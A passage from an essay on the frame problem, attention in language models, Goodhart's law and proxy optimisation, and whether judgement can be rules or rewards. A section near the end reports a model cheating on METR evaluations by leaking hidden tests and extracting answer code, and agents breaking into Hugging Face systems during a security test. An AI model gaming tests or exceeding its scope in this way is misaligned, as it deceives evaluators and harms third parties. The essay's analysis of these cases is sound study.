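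Fodor also raised a problem for the default assumption that things stay the same. He defined a *fridgeon* as any particle that exists while his refrigerator is switched on. When he switches the refrigerator off, every particle in the universe stops being a fridgeon. A logician can write this down in one line, but once such concepts are allowed, most things no longer stay the same when somebody acts. The default works only if somebody has already chosen sensible concepts, and choosing them is part of framing.

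Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised AI from the 1960s onwards, asked how a program could recognise the situation it was in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his worry with a robot that takes a teacup from a cupboard. If the robot is making tea, it matters that it can now fill the cup, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that part of the shelf is now bare. A programmer can write a list of relevant facts for each task, but the robot then has to tell which task it is doing. It would have to do so from features of the situation, and which features count depends on a wider context, which the robot also has to recognise. Dreyfus wrote that the programmer faces "a regress of contexts".

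*Why artificial intelligence has brought scientists and philosophers together* (Crease, 2019) retells the argument as a dispute between Dreyfus and Minsky about betting on horses. Minsky thought a program could bet well if its frame, by which he meant a data structure, had places for the horse's age, its past wins and the jockey's record. Dreyfus answered that the horse's allergies or the jockey's mood might decide a particular race. A programmer can add those, along with a test for when they matter, but the program then needs some way to tell when to apply the test. This problem closely resembles an older regress in which every rule needs another rule for applying it.

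The argument is a good one against the programs Dreyfus had in view, but it assumes that an agent recognises a context by first selecting features and then applying something like a rule to them, and that each selection needs another step of the same kind. People recognise contexts without an endless series of such steps, so there must be another way to do it. Dreyfus agreed, and followed Martin Heidegger in holding that people are at home in a familiar world before they start to analyse it. According to Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, Dreyfus traced the frame problem partly to the assumption that internal representations guide intelligent behaviour. Wheeler describes the problem as explaining how "non-magical systems" can be sensitive to relevance that changes with the context. That description doesn't restrict the answer to living systems, so a machine built on different principles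 might qualify.

### How a language model weighs its input

A language model is a neural network, a large array of adjustable numbers that turns an input into an output. It has no list of facts with rules for when each one counts. Most current models use a design called the transformer, whose central mechanism is *attention*. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain attention with the sentence "The student chose the class because it was easy". Linking "it" to "the class" helps the model predict what comes next, and the standard transformer does this through attention.

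1. It splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. At this point the vector for "it" does not yet depend on what the rest of the sentence is about.
2. From each vector it computes three more, a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. Roughly, the query represents what sort of information the token could use, the key represents what sort it has to offer, and the value is the information itself.
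3. It compares the query for "it" with the key of every token up to that point by multiplying them number by number and adding up the products. A high total is a good match.
4. It turns these totals into weights that are all positive and add up to one.
5. It mixes the values in those proportions and adds the result to the vector for "it".

If $q_i$ is the query of token $i$, $k_j$ is the key of token $j$, and $d$ is the length of these vectors, the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is:

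$$w_{ij}=\frac{e^{\,q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}}{\sum_m e^{\,q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt d}}$$

Suppose the exponents are 3 for "class", 1 for "student" and 0 for "because", and ignore the other words. The weights are then about 84%, 11% and 4%, so the new vector for "it" contains mostly information about the class. A model runs many of these comparisons in parallel, in units called attention heads, each with its own way of computing queries and keys. The next layer of the network repeats the process with the updated vectors.

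The model learns to link pronouns to nouns during training, without being given a rule for it. It predicts the next token in a huge quantity of text, and after each batch an algorithm slightly adjusts the numbers that produce the queries and keys, in whichever direction would have reduced the error. Those numbers stay fixed after training, but the model computes new weights for every text it reads, so "class", which gets a high weight in this sentence, may get almost none in another.

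The logical version of the frame problem doesn't arise here, because the model doesn't deduce anything from axioms about change. It can conclude that there is a blue object in the garden without 9,900 axioms or a substitute for them. But its conclusions aren't guaranteed to be right, whereas those of a logical program with correct axioms are.

Attention also gets past the trouble that Dennett's R2D1 had, even though the model still checks what is irrelevant. In the basic version of the design, each head compares every token with itself and every earlier one, which comes to about half a million comparisons for a text of 1,000 tokens and about five billion for 100,000. Checking everything in a text of limited length is feasible because each comparison takes a little arithmetic instead of a proof, and because the hardware does a great many at once.

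A model stops working on a token when it reaches its last layer, which is a crude solution to Hamlet's problem of when to stop thinking. Recent models complicate this by writing out a chain of reasoning before they reply. How long they go on depends on habits they picked up in training, so whether they stop at the right point depends on how good those habits are.

Attention makes the most philosophical difference to Dreyfus's regress. Dreyfus saw that relevance depends on context and that recognising the context depends on relevance, and he inferred that a program could never get started. A transformer starts with a rough version of both. The early layers use rough vectors to assign rough weights, the weights produce vectors that reflect the context somewhat better, and later layers use these vectors to assign better weights. The model doesn't have to settle either relevance or context before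 it starts on the other, and the process ends after a fixed number of layers. This removes the argument that no program could get relevance right, though it doesn't prove that a model will.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks how a set of sentence-like representations could capture relevance that is open-ended and sensitive to context. Attention doesn't answer this question, because transformers don't store their knowledge as a set of sentences. Fodor could still say that he was right about the machines he was discussing.

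A more practical limit is that attention distributes weight only over the text in front of the model. If nothing in the clinic's prompt mentions the bus, the model can't give it any weight. The model may still suggest that patients have trouble with transport, since this is common in its training text. To find out that this particular bus has stopped running, it would have to ask somebody or look it up.

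### How well models ignore what doesn't matter

Experiments on models' internal workings support the idea that learned relevance can be general. Millière and Buckner describe work by Yiwei Wu and colleagues (2025), who trained a transformer to find the value of a variable in short programs where one variable may be a copy of another, which is a copy of a third. The model first used shallow shortcuts, but later in training it developed attention heads that passed information along the chain of copies, whatever the variables or their values. The experimenters confirmed this by altering the model's internal state. These programs are a very limited domain, but within it the model had learned which parts of a program were relevant to the answer and had not merely memorised cases.

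Large models trained on ordinary text separate relevant from irrelevant features less cleanly. Some that solve advanced mathematical problems have failed at variations on the old question of whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. The usual explanation is that irrelevant features of a problem, such as its resemblance to a famous one, influence the model too much. In another 2025 experiment, Kim and colleagues found a circuit (a part of the network that does a particular job) that handles syllogisms regardless of their content. Other parts of the model could override this circuit when the conclusion conflicted with what the model had learned about the world.

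People have the same weakness. Many will accept the invalid argument "all flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers" because they know the conclusion is true. Lampinen and colleagues found in 2024 that language models are biased in the same direction and are less confident on the problems that take people longer. So being distracted by irrelevant content can't by itself show that a system lacks judgement, unless people lack it too.

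Shoko Oka's *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) tries to test the philosophical problem directly. Each model plays a guide in a city and receives ten facts, including a broken-down car, children playing in a square, an apartment building that could collapse at any moment, delayed trains, free ice cream at a shopping mall, and mimosa in bloom. A visitor wants to go to the library, and the model has to identify which facts affect the trip and propose a route. It is then told that the path near the café is closed and that the visitor also wants to take a train to a museum afterwards, and it has to revise the plan.

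Oka ran the task five times on each of 13 models, counting an ordinary and a compressed version of one model separately. ChatGPT-4o marked the answers out of 10 on six criteria, such as selecting relevant information and adapting to the changes, for a maximum of 60. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6, ChatGPT-4o 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. The open models averaged between 0 and 28, but they were all very small, so their scores are weak evidence about open models in general. Most of the models scored higher on a second task, about the meaning of an invented word.

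The closed path is a useful part of the test because it checks for what Dennett thought was the mark of intelligence, a change of behaviour when a relevant fact changes. The grading is harder to trust. ChatGPT-4o was the only grader and graded its own answers too, although it didn't see the models' names and gave o3 a higher score than itself. Oka says the ordinary and compressed versions of Microsoft's Phi 3 gave answers with the same content on the surface, yet ChatGPT-4o scored them 28 and 19. Either the answers differed more than that description suggests, or scores can shift for no good reason by nine points, more than the gap between o3 and ChatGPT-4o. Oka acknowledges the need for human graders.

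A bigger problem for anyone who wants to draw a philosophical conclusion is that the prompt settles much of what is relevant in advance. Dennett's second robot faced an unlimited number of implications, whereas Oka's models choose from ten facts, are told that the visitor is going to the library, and are asked to say what can be ignored. The prompt also includes no map, so no one could know whether the square is on the way. A careful guide would ask, but none of the six criteria covers noticing missing information. The right answer isn't always clear, either. The grader criticised ChatGPT-4o for being inconsistent about windows that suddenly start flashing in a distant building, which might be nothing or might be a fire.

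### Relevance as a method

Some researchers now build the search for relevance into the software around a model. *Realize What Matters* (Theologitis, Light and colleagues, 2026) bases its design on relevance realisation, a cognitive science theory by John Vervaeke and colleagues. According to the theory, people cope with more information than they can hold in mind because they keep adjusting what they attend to. What is relevant depends on their goals and becomes clear only as they interact with their surroundings.

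R3Con is a method for answering questions about collections of documents too large for a model to read at once. The paper's running example is the question of how many people Dracula kills on his voyage to England and during his stay in Bram Stoker's *Dracula*, a novel made up of letters, diaries and newspaper cuttings. A ship's captain writes in his log that he will tie his hands to the wheel, and a separate newspaper report describes an unidentified corpse lashed to the helm of a ship. A reader has to connect the two to count the captain among the victims.

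R3Con first has a model read each document alongside the question and write a note on what the document contributes. In a second round, the model rereads each document with its notes on all the others, so it can now identify the corpse in the newspaper as the captain. R3Con withholds the earlier note on the document being read because that note might mislead the model. The model then designs a table or other structure suited to the question, such as a list of deaths with names, causes and evidence, and fills it in from the documents. Finally, a coding agent searches the structure and answers the question. R3Con found all 13 victims, while nine rival methods missed some.

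Theologitis and colleagues then tested the method on CorpusQA and Loong, two benchmarks of questions about large collections, using the same mid-sized model for nearly all the rival methods. They also removed each part of the method in turn.

| Method | CorpusQA | Loong |
|---|---|---|
| R3Con | 70.6% | 37.4% |
| R3Con without the notes on relevance | 52.6% | 24.0% |
| R3Con without the structure | 63.2% | 33.0% |
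| Best rival method | 50.8% | 29.0% |

The notes on relevance clearly matter more than the structure, but perhaps not for the reason the theory gives. The researchers report that accuracy falls only slightly with fewer rounds, which means one round instead of the usual two. In the first round, the model has no notes on other documents. Later stages combine all the notes, so some of the connecting happens there. Even so, most of the benefit on these benchmarks seems to come from reading each document with a question in mind, and little from rereading it in light of the others.

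The researchers also put the CorpusQA documents in a folder and gave the task to Claude Code, a general coding agent, running Anthropic's much stronger Sonnet 5. It scored 70% at a cost of $1,625, compared with 71% and $439 for R3Con. A strong enough model apparently finds most of what is relevant without anyone designing the search for it, which makes the theory look even less essential. The method's main benefit is that it lets a small model do the same for about a quarter of the price.

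### Learnable, or learnable once there is a purpose

Relevance has turned out to be learnable. Dreyfus and Fodor doubted that any program could pick out what matters from an open-ended stock of facts. Models now do this routinely, though imperfectly, and without the kind of rules that the regress concerned. They would easily answer written questions about the sandwich and the teacup.

The opposing conclusion is that models find what is relevant only after a prompt gives them a purpose. In Oka's example, that purpose is a visitor's wish to go to the library. R3Con inserts the question at every stage where the model reads a document. The coding agents in Every's benchmark never considered a rewrite when they were prompted only to fix errors. Millière and Buckner note that most agents built on language models still get their goals from designers.

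Both conclusions fit the evidence, and the second is less damaging to machines than it sounds. Facts are relevant only to some purpose, and a person who heard Oka's ten facts without the library would also have to ask what they were for. Vervaeke has gone further and argued, with Johannes Jaeger and others, that cognition is not computational. That makes his work an odd basis for software, and it bears on whether choosing what matters requires having something at stake. But even if people always supply the purpose, its breadth matters a great deal. A manager who asks for reminder messages has already excluded the bus. If she asks instead why patients aren't seeing a doctor, she still supplies the purpose, but a system that identifies the bus as the reason has done the part of the framing that she got wrong when she asked for reminders.

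Neither Oka nor Theologitis and colleagues tested anything that broad. A better test could build on the teacup example, where what matters depends on whether the robot is making tea or cleaning. An experimenter would give a model the same folder of documents for two different purposes and check whether its selection changes as it should. The experimenter would then remove the one document that settles the question and check whether the model notices that something is missing.

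## What optimisation does to what a specification omits

A system is often given a measure in place of its purpose, and the harm done by the measure's omissions depends on how hard the system optimises it. While the clinic manager's assistant only rewords text messages, it hardly matters that missed appointments are a *proxy*, an incomplete stand-in, for what she wants, because he can lower the figure only by getting more patients to come. If she offers him a large bonus and lets him edit the patient list, he has a reason and the means to remove unreliable patients instead. Her specification never protected those patients, but the omission does no harm until she makes these changes.

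### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed, while writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that Goodhart meant genuine regularities and not coincidences. Such regularities hold only under the institutions of the time, and a policy that relies on them can change those institutions. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, credit Keith Hoskin with the later and better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", and Marilyn Strathern with making it popular.

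*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which a proxy can diverge from a goal. The mildest is *regressional*. If the assistant tries twenty wordings on fifty patients each and keeps the best, he selects partly for a good message and partly for a lucky batch of patients, so the winner will probably do less well next month. This happens with any inexact measure, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats it as the easiest form to deal with, because anyone who knows how noisy the measure is can discount the result.

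The *extremal* form appears when selection reaches values at which the old relationship no longer holds. Two reminders may bring in more patients than one, but thirty might make people block the clinic's number. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its range, so its readings no longer correspond to the damage.

In the *causal* form, somebody changes the measure without changing what it used to indicate. Patients who confirm by text usually turn up. If the assistant sets the system to confirm on patients' behalf, confirmations rise without any increase in attendance.

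The *adversarial* form involves somebody with their own goals. In the standard story, which may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. The assistant who edits the patient list for his bonus does much the same.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the regressional form doesn't seem to be what the original law was about, and that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful. The first objection is a good one, because a message that wins partly by luck is still probably better than most of the others, so using the measure as a target has helped the clinic somewhat.

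### When pushing on a proxy still helps

Whether optimising a proxy further helps or harms the goal depends largely on how often the proxy is badly wrong. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect depends on the *tail* of the gap between the proxy and the goal, meaning how likely very large gaps are. They call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless for the goal, and strong when it does harm.

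Majka and El-Mhamdi add a benign case. They write the measure $M$ as the goal $G$ plus a gap, and represent optimisation as keeping only the candidates whose measure exceeds a threshold $m$, which then rises. If the goal and the gap are independent, both follow bell curves, and the goal varies more than the gap, then for a high threshold:

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M>m]\approx\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(\text{gap})}\,m$$

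If the goal's variance is four times the gap's, about 80% of an extreme score comes from the goal, however high the threshold is. But as the threshold rises, the correlation between measure and goal among the candidates above it shrinks towards zero. The measure becomes a poor guide to which of the best candidates is better, as the proverb predicts, although selecting for higher scores still improves the goal.

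Large gaps change this. Suppose a search generates candidate programs and keeps the one with the highest test score. One candidate in a thousand gets a perfect score by exploiting a bug, and no other candidate quite reaches that score. The chance that the winner is an exploit is about 1% with ten candidates, 63% with a thousand, and nearly 100% with ten thousand. The tests are the same in each case, and someone who had run only the small search would have good reason to trust them.

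In this example, the exploiting programs might still be decent. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a worse case, in which large gaps tend to occur where the goal's value is low. Selecting for an extreme score then selects for a bad outcome, and the goal's expected value falls towards its minimum.

### Two theorems about omitted attributes

These results assume that the gap arises by chance. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a more systematic error, in which the proxy omits things that somebody cares about and that compete for the same resources as the things it rewards.

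Their model describes the world by $L$ attributes, $s_1,\dots,s_L$, each with a minimum value. A person's utility $U(s)$ rises with every attribute. Limited resources impose a constraint $C(s)\le 0$, where $C$ also rises with every attribute. The person can act only through a robot, and can give it only a proxy for her utility that depends on fewer than $L$ of the attributes. Listing everything she values would take too long, even if some reward (the number a learning system is trained to maximise) could in principle express it all. The robot then changes the world step by step, always within the constraint, until the proxy reaches its maximum or is growing without limit.

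Their first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute. This would increase the proxy score, so the state would not be final.

This needn't be a disaster, since the floor may be a comfortable one. Their second theorem gives the conditions for a disaster. It requires that, for every level of utility $u$, the set of possible states that are at least that good,

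$$\{s : C(s)\le 0 \ \text{ and }\ U(s)\ge u\},$$

is *compact*, which here means that the set includes its boundary and doesn't stretch off to infinity. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Then, for any incomplete proxy and any level of utility, however low, complete optimisation takes the person down to that level or below it, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The choice of optimisation algorithm makes no difference. The condition is also necessary: where it fails, there is some incomplete proxy that a robot can push as far as possible while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

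A small example satisfies the condition. The clinic's staff have 100 hours a week, of which they spend $a$ preventing missed appointments and $b$ treating patients. Suppose the value of the clinic's work is $U=\ln a+\ln b$, so an extra hour on either activity is worth less the more hours it already has. The proxy rewards only $a$.

| Hours preventing missed appointments ($a$) | Hours treating patients ($b$) | Utility |
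|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 7.38 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.82 |
| 80 | 20 | 7.38 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | about 0 |
| 99.9999 | 0.0001 | about −4.6 |

Between 20 and 50 hours, the proxy and the utility rise together. A manager who ran a trial over that range would correctly conclude that rewarding $a$ was good for the clinic. At 80 hours the clinic is back where it started, and past that point it is worse off than it would be with no optimisation. The last rows of the table are unrealistic for a clinic (0.01 hours is 36 seconds), but they show that "without limit" means utility keeps falling, even below 0, as long as $b$ can get closer to zero.

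Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content variety and community well-being, but reward only revenue and engagement because these are easier to measure. In their simulation, total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls, whichever two attributes the designers reward.

### Where the theorems don't apply

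The theorems concern only omissions that somebody cares about, so leaving the weather out of a chess problem stays harmless however hard anyone optimises.

Optimisation reduces an omitted good only if the good also competes with the target, for example by using the same resources. If a polite message takes no longer to write than a rude one, the assistant saves no time by being rude. But nothing in the proxy protects politeness, so if he found that rude messages brought in more patients, he would have a reason to be rude even though politeness takes no extra staff time.

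A high enough floor also prevents the disaster. If the law required the clinic to spend at least 40 hours a week on treatment, even an optimiser that pushed the proxy as far as possible would stop at $a=60$ and $b=40$. Utility there is 7.78, which is higher than at the starting point and almost as high as under the best possible split. So a proxy that would be dangerous alone can work quite well when combined with a rule about something it omits.

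The decline also depends on how far one good can replace another. If the value of the clinic's work were $a+b$, moving hours from treatment to reminders would leave the total at 100. The theorems describe the end result of optimisation, so they don't imply that it has done harm by any particular date. A robot that stopped at 50 hours because it was too weak to go further would only have helped the clinic.

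These limits matter for Shipper's argument, which starts from the claim that a frame is partial and draws conclusions about what optimisation can achieve inside it. The fact that a frame is partial does not determine how much is lost by optimising inside it. A model that improves on a benchmark must get worse at something the benchmark omits only if the two compete, for example for the model's capacity or the developers' time.

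### Revising the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is to forbid the robot to change anything the proxy omits. Gains in the proxy are then real gains, but someone has to identify a large and mostly unknown set of things to protect. The remedy can also rule out useful trades. In the clinic example, it would fix treatment at 80 hours, and since all 100 hours are already in use, reminders could never get more than 20.

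The other remedy is to let the person revise the proxy over time. At regular intervals, she looks at the state of the world and either gives the robot a new proxy, keeps the old one or switches the robot off. This isn't enough by itself, because a wasteful robot might destroy a great deal of an omitted good for a tiny gain in a rewarded one. Against the worst such robot, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. The argument for this remedy therefore assumes that the robot is efficient, meaning that it takes from the omitted attributes only what it uses to raise the proxy.

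The person then has to work out what to reward next. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the utility gained from a little more of it, divided by what that little more uses up of the constraint:

$$\text{sensitivity of } i=\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}$$

They prove that if the proxy covers the attributes with the highest sensitivities, any gain in it is a gain in true utility, as long as the world stays close enough to where it started. The person can keep making such gains by updating the proxy before the world has moved too far. In the clinic example the sensitivities are $1/a$ and $1/b$. At the start they are 0.05 and 0.0125, so an extra hour on reminders is worth four times as much as an extra hour of treatment, and the manager should reward reminders. She should stop when each gets 50 hours, because the sensitivities are then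 equal.

The robot's speed also matters. If it moves five hours a week from treatment to reminders, a manager who checks after six weeks finds the best split. If she checks after fifteen weeks, she finds 95 hours allocated to reminders and a utility of 6.16, well below its starting value. The guarantee therefore requires the robot to change the world slowly enough for people to react. It also requires the robot not to interfere with their ability to change its proxy.

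Combining the remedies gives a stronger result. If the person always includes the most and the least sensitive attributes in the proxy, and the robot holds everything else fixed, the process converges on the best possible state. The proof needs both sets of assumptions, and each set is hard to satisfy in practice.

The person in this model does a framer's work throughout the optimisation. A proxy that was right in the first week is wrong by the seventh, although her values haven't changed and she made no mistake. This gives a mathematical reason for the practice that Schön observed in architects, who work within a frame and change it when they see the results.

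But the model also makes her job much easier than it really is. There, she can see the whole state of the world and knows how much she values everything in it, and her only handicap is that she can't fit it all into one proxy. The real clinic manager doesn't know that the bus has stopped running. She could check every week how much she values each item on her list and still not learn that an item was missing.

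The proofs do not require the reviser to be human. A machine that could estimate the sensitivities could update the proxy just as well. But if its estimates left out something people valued, it would be optimising a larger but still incomplete proxy, and the second theorem would apply to that proxy too. Somebody would still have to compare the machine's estimates with what people value.

### Three scores from the same runs

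It can be hard to establish even what a proxy has measured. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had this problem when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's predecessor to GPT-6 Astra. METR gives a model software tasks, records how long each one takes a skilled person, and estimates the model's *time horizon*, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task disallows. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Sol's time horizon depends on how one treats these runs.

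| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | outside the range METR considers reliable |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes the lowest figure as roughly equal to that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and converts the highest to nearly seven working weeks.

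Evaluators can agree on what happened in every run and still report different success rates, depending on how they count cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, cheats on five and fails three. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 40% if the cheating runs are excluded, since two of the remaining five are successes.

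The runs can't settle the choice, partly because they don't show whether a model that copied the answer could have solved the task honestly. Counting the run as a failure assumes that it couldn't, so 11.3 hours may underestimate what Sol can do. Discarding the runs avoids that assumption, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. To find out what Sol can do honestly, an evaluator would have to close the loopholes and run the tasks again.

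The choice also depends on what the number is for. A company that wants working software has no use for a stolen answer, and little use for code that passes every test but that no maintainer would accept. A security team that wants to know what the model can achieve by any means has good reason to count at least some exploits as successes. Even calling an exploit "cheating" assumes a view of what the task was supposed to be, and METR believes that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

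The three figures are still not equally sensible. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which for most purposes is clearly better than rewarding it. But METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It instead used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to judge that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR reports that the review didn't change its conclusions.

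Sol's behaviour fits the adversarial form of Goodhart's law. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), an earlier study of how proxies fail when optimised, says its results are unlikely to capture that form because the models it used were too weak to manipulate a proxy. It adds that this could change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model fits Sol less well, since Sol raised its test scores by finding a way to pass that the designers had not closed off, rather than by gradually shifting resources away from something the tests omitted.

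In July 2026, during a security test, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published by METR, that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how they were being scored.

According to its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI then built a new evaluation, informed by the incident, of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its intended scope. Sol without its production safeguards did so in 48% of cases, and Astra in none. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend this kind of revision, although here it came after the harm. The figures are OpenAI's own, and the score of zero covers only the kinds of overreach that the test includes. If developers train models against the test, it also becomes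 a target for optimisation.

Models might eventually design such tests themselves. METR's original tasks could reveal little about the ability to choose a good measure. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's acknowledgement that automatic scoring tends to reduce "the need for sensible value judgments". METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks, including one that asked models to design new evaluations. METR's staff did not consider any of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review.

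Deciding what to measure is a large part of choosing a problem, so this is some of the most direct evidence for the empirical claim that present systems choose problems less well than they solve them. It comes from one organisation's staff judging what would be useful to them, so it can't show how well models would design measures for a clinic. Newsroom America also gives a likely reason for the weakness. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a score on its own attempts, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where people may not find out for a long time whether they chose well.

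## Whether judgement can be written down as rules or rewards

When a target doesn't work as intended, a manager may try to write a better one or add rules for when it applies. Philosophers have long argued that no set of rules can replace judgement, because somebody has to judge how to apply the rules. Dreyfus's regress of contexts is a later, related argument.

### Rules for applying rules

Immanuel Kant argued in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781, revised 1787; A133/B172) that applying a rule takes judgement, because a person has to tell whether a case falls under it. A second rule could explain how to tell, but applying that rule would also take judgement. Kant concluded that judgement is "a peculiar talent which can be practised only, and cannot be taught". He added that a doctor may know many excellent rules of medicine and still go wrong in applying them to a patient.

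Suppose the clinic's receptionist is told to send urgent cases straight to the doctor. She asks what counts as urgent, and the manager says that chest pain does. Then a man arrives whose chest has ached since he moved a piano. The manager can add a rule for such cases, but each new rule settles only some cases and also contains new words for the receptionist to apply.

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle used the regress to argue against the theory that acting intelligently means first consulting instructions and then carrying them out. People can consult instructions stupidly, like a cook who recalls the recipe for the wrong dish, so consulting them well also takes intelligence. If every intelligent act needed an earlier intelligent act of consultation, nobody could begin. Ryle also pointed out that a witty person can make good jokes without being able to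 give a recipe for them.

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson objected in *Knowing How* (2001) that people can use what they know without first calling it to mind. Someone who knows that turning the knob opens the door just turns the knob. This is a good reply to Ryle's larger claim that knowing how to do something is different from knowing facts. But it doesn't count against the present point, because they also hold that knowledge can guide an action without a further instruction on how to use it.

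The problem in Kant's and Ryle's examples also arises for rules without vague words like "urgent", as an example in Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) shows. A pupil learns to add 2 and does it correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012, and insists that he is going on in the same way. Everything he wrote earlier fits the rule "add 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that". His teacher can explain further, but the pupil can take that explanation in an unexpected way too. Wittgenstein concluded that there must be a way of grasping a rule that isn't an interpretation of it, and that people show this grasp in what they do from case to case.

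### What stops the regress

These arguments show that anyone who follows an explicit rule must at some point act without consulting another one. The arguments don't show what kind of thing can do that. Kant credited a natural talent, and Wittgenstein pointed to training and shared custom, but machinery can do it too. When a pocket calculator adds 2 to 1000, its circuits change state and it displays 1002 without looking up how to use the rule for addition.

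A follower of Wittgenstein might answer that the calculator is adding only because people use it for addition, and that people decide when it has gone wrong. That may be right about what makes an answer correct, but the machine still produces correct answers. The calculator has no judgement, and it is relevant here only because it ends a regress without understanding anything.

The regress therefore shows that judgement can't consist entirely of consulting rules, whether the judge is a person or a program. A language model doesn't work that way. Its programmers could write down every arithmetical operation it performs, but none of those operations is a rule about chest pain.

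In his essay for Every, Shipper writes that AI makes cheap "whatever can be made explicit enough to train on". That includes more than people can state as rules. An experienced nurse may be unable to explain how she spots an urgent case, but a record of ten thousand of her decisions is explicit enough to train on. Kant's argument gives no reason to think such training must fail.

### Replacing the rule with a score

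A reward avoids part of Kant's difficulty, because the manager can score the results without stating what to do in each case. But she still needs to know whether a score can capture everything she wants.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed that all goals and purposes "can be well thought of as" maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) examines this proposal.

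Sutton also co-wrote a different proposal that is easy to confuse with it. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) suggests that intelligence and all its abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. In its imagined example, an agent receives +1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, the agent may have to recognise pebbles, understand tides, persuade people to help and eventually build a corporation. The paper's real example is AlphaZero, a program that received +1 for winning a game of Go and −1 for losing. It discovered new openings and learned to play safe when ahead.

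The reward hypothesis is about which goals a number can express, while "reward is enough" is about which abilities an agent can develop by pursuing one goal. Either could be true without the other. If an agent became highly intelligent by learning to collect pebbles, that would not prove that a number can express what the clinic manager wants. And even if a number could express it perfectly, an agent might learn to achieve it too slowly to be useful, since Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about the speed of learning.

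TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) dismisses the thesis as "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and complains that its defenders repeat it instead of giving specific evidence. The complaint about evidence is a little unfair, because AlphaZero is specific evidence, though from a game in which nobody disputes what counts as winning. The charge of vagueness is stronger, because Silver and colleagues grant that a suitably chosen reward can encode any behaviour. Saying that behaviour "can be understood as" maximising reward therefore rules out very little unless the reward is simple and somebody fixes it in advance.

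If Silver and colleagues are right, their thesis counts against the strong reading of Shipper's conclusion, that mastering a frame does not make a system a framer. The pebble collector would have to work out whether its real problem was transport, tides or a shortage of helpers, which is framing. But it would never assess whether pebbles were worth collecting. Silver and colleagues also expect intelligence to emerge from almost any reward in a rich enough environment. If so, a system's intelligence would not be evidence that anybody had chosen its reward well.

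A reward is also not always written down. Another of their examples is a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness, which a person might judge by occasional inspection. They note that human feedback can even turn "I'll know it when I see it" into a goal. The robot receives a number, but nobody has put the inspector's judgement into words or a formula, and she has to judge again at every visit. So the reward hypothesis could be true of goals that nobody can state.

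### Five conditions on a goal

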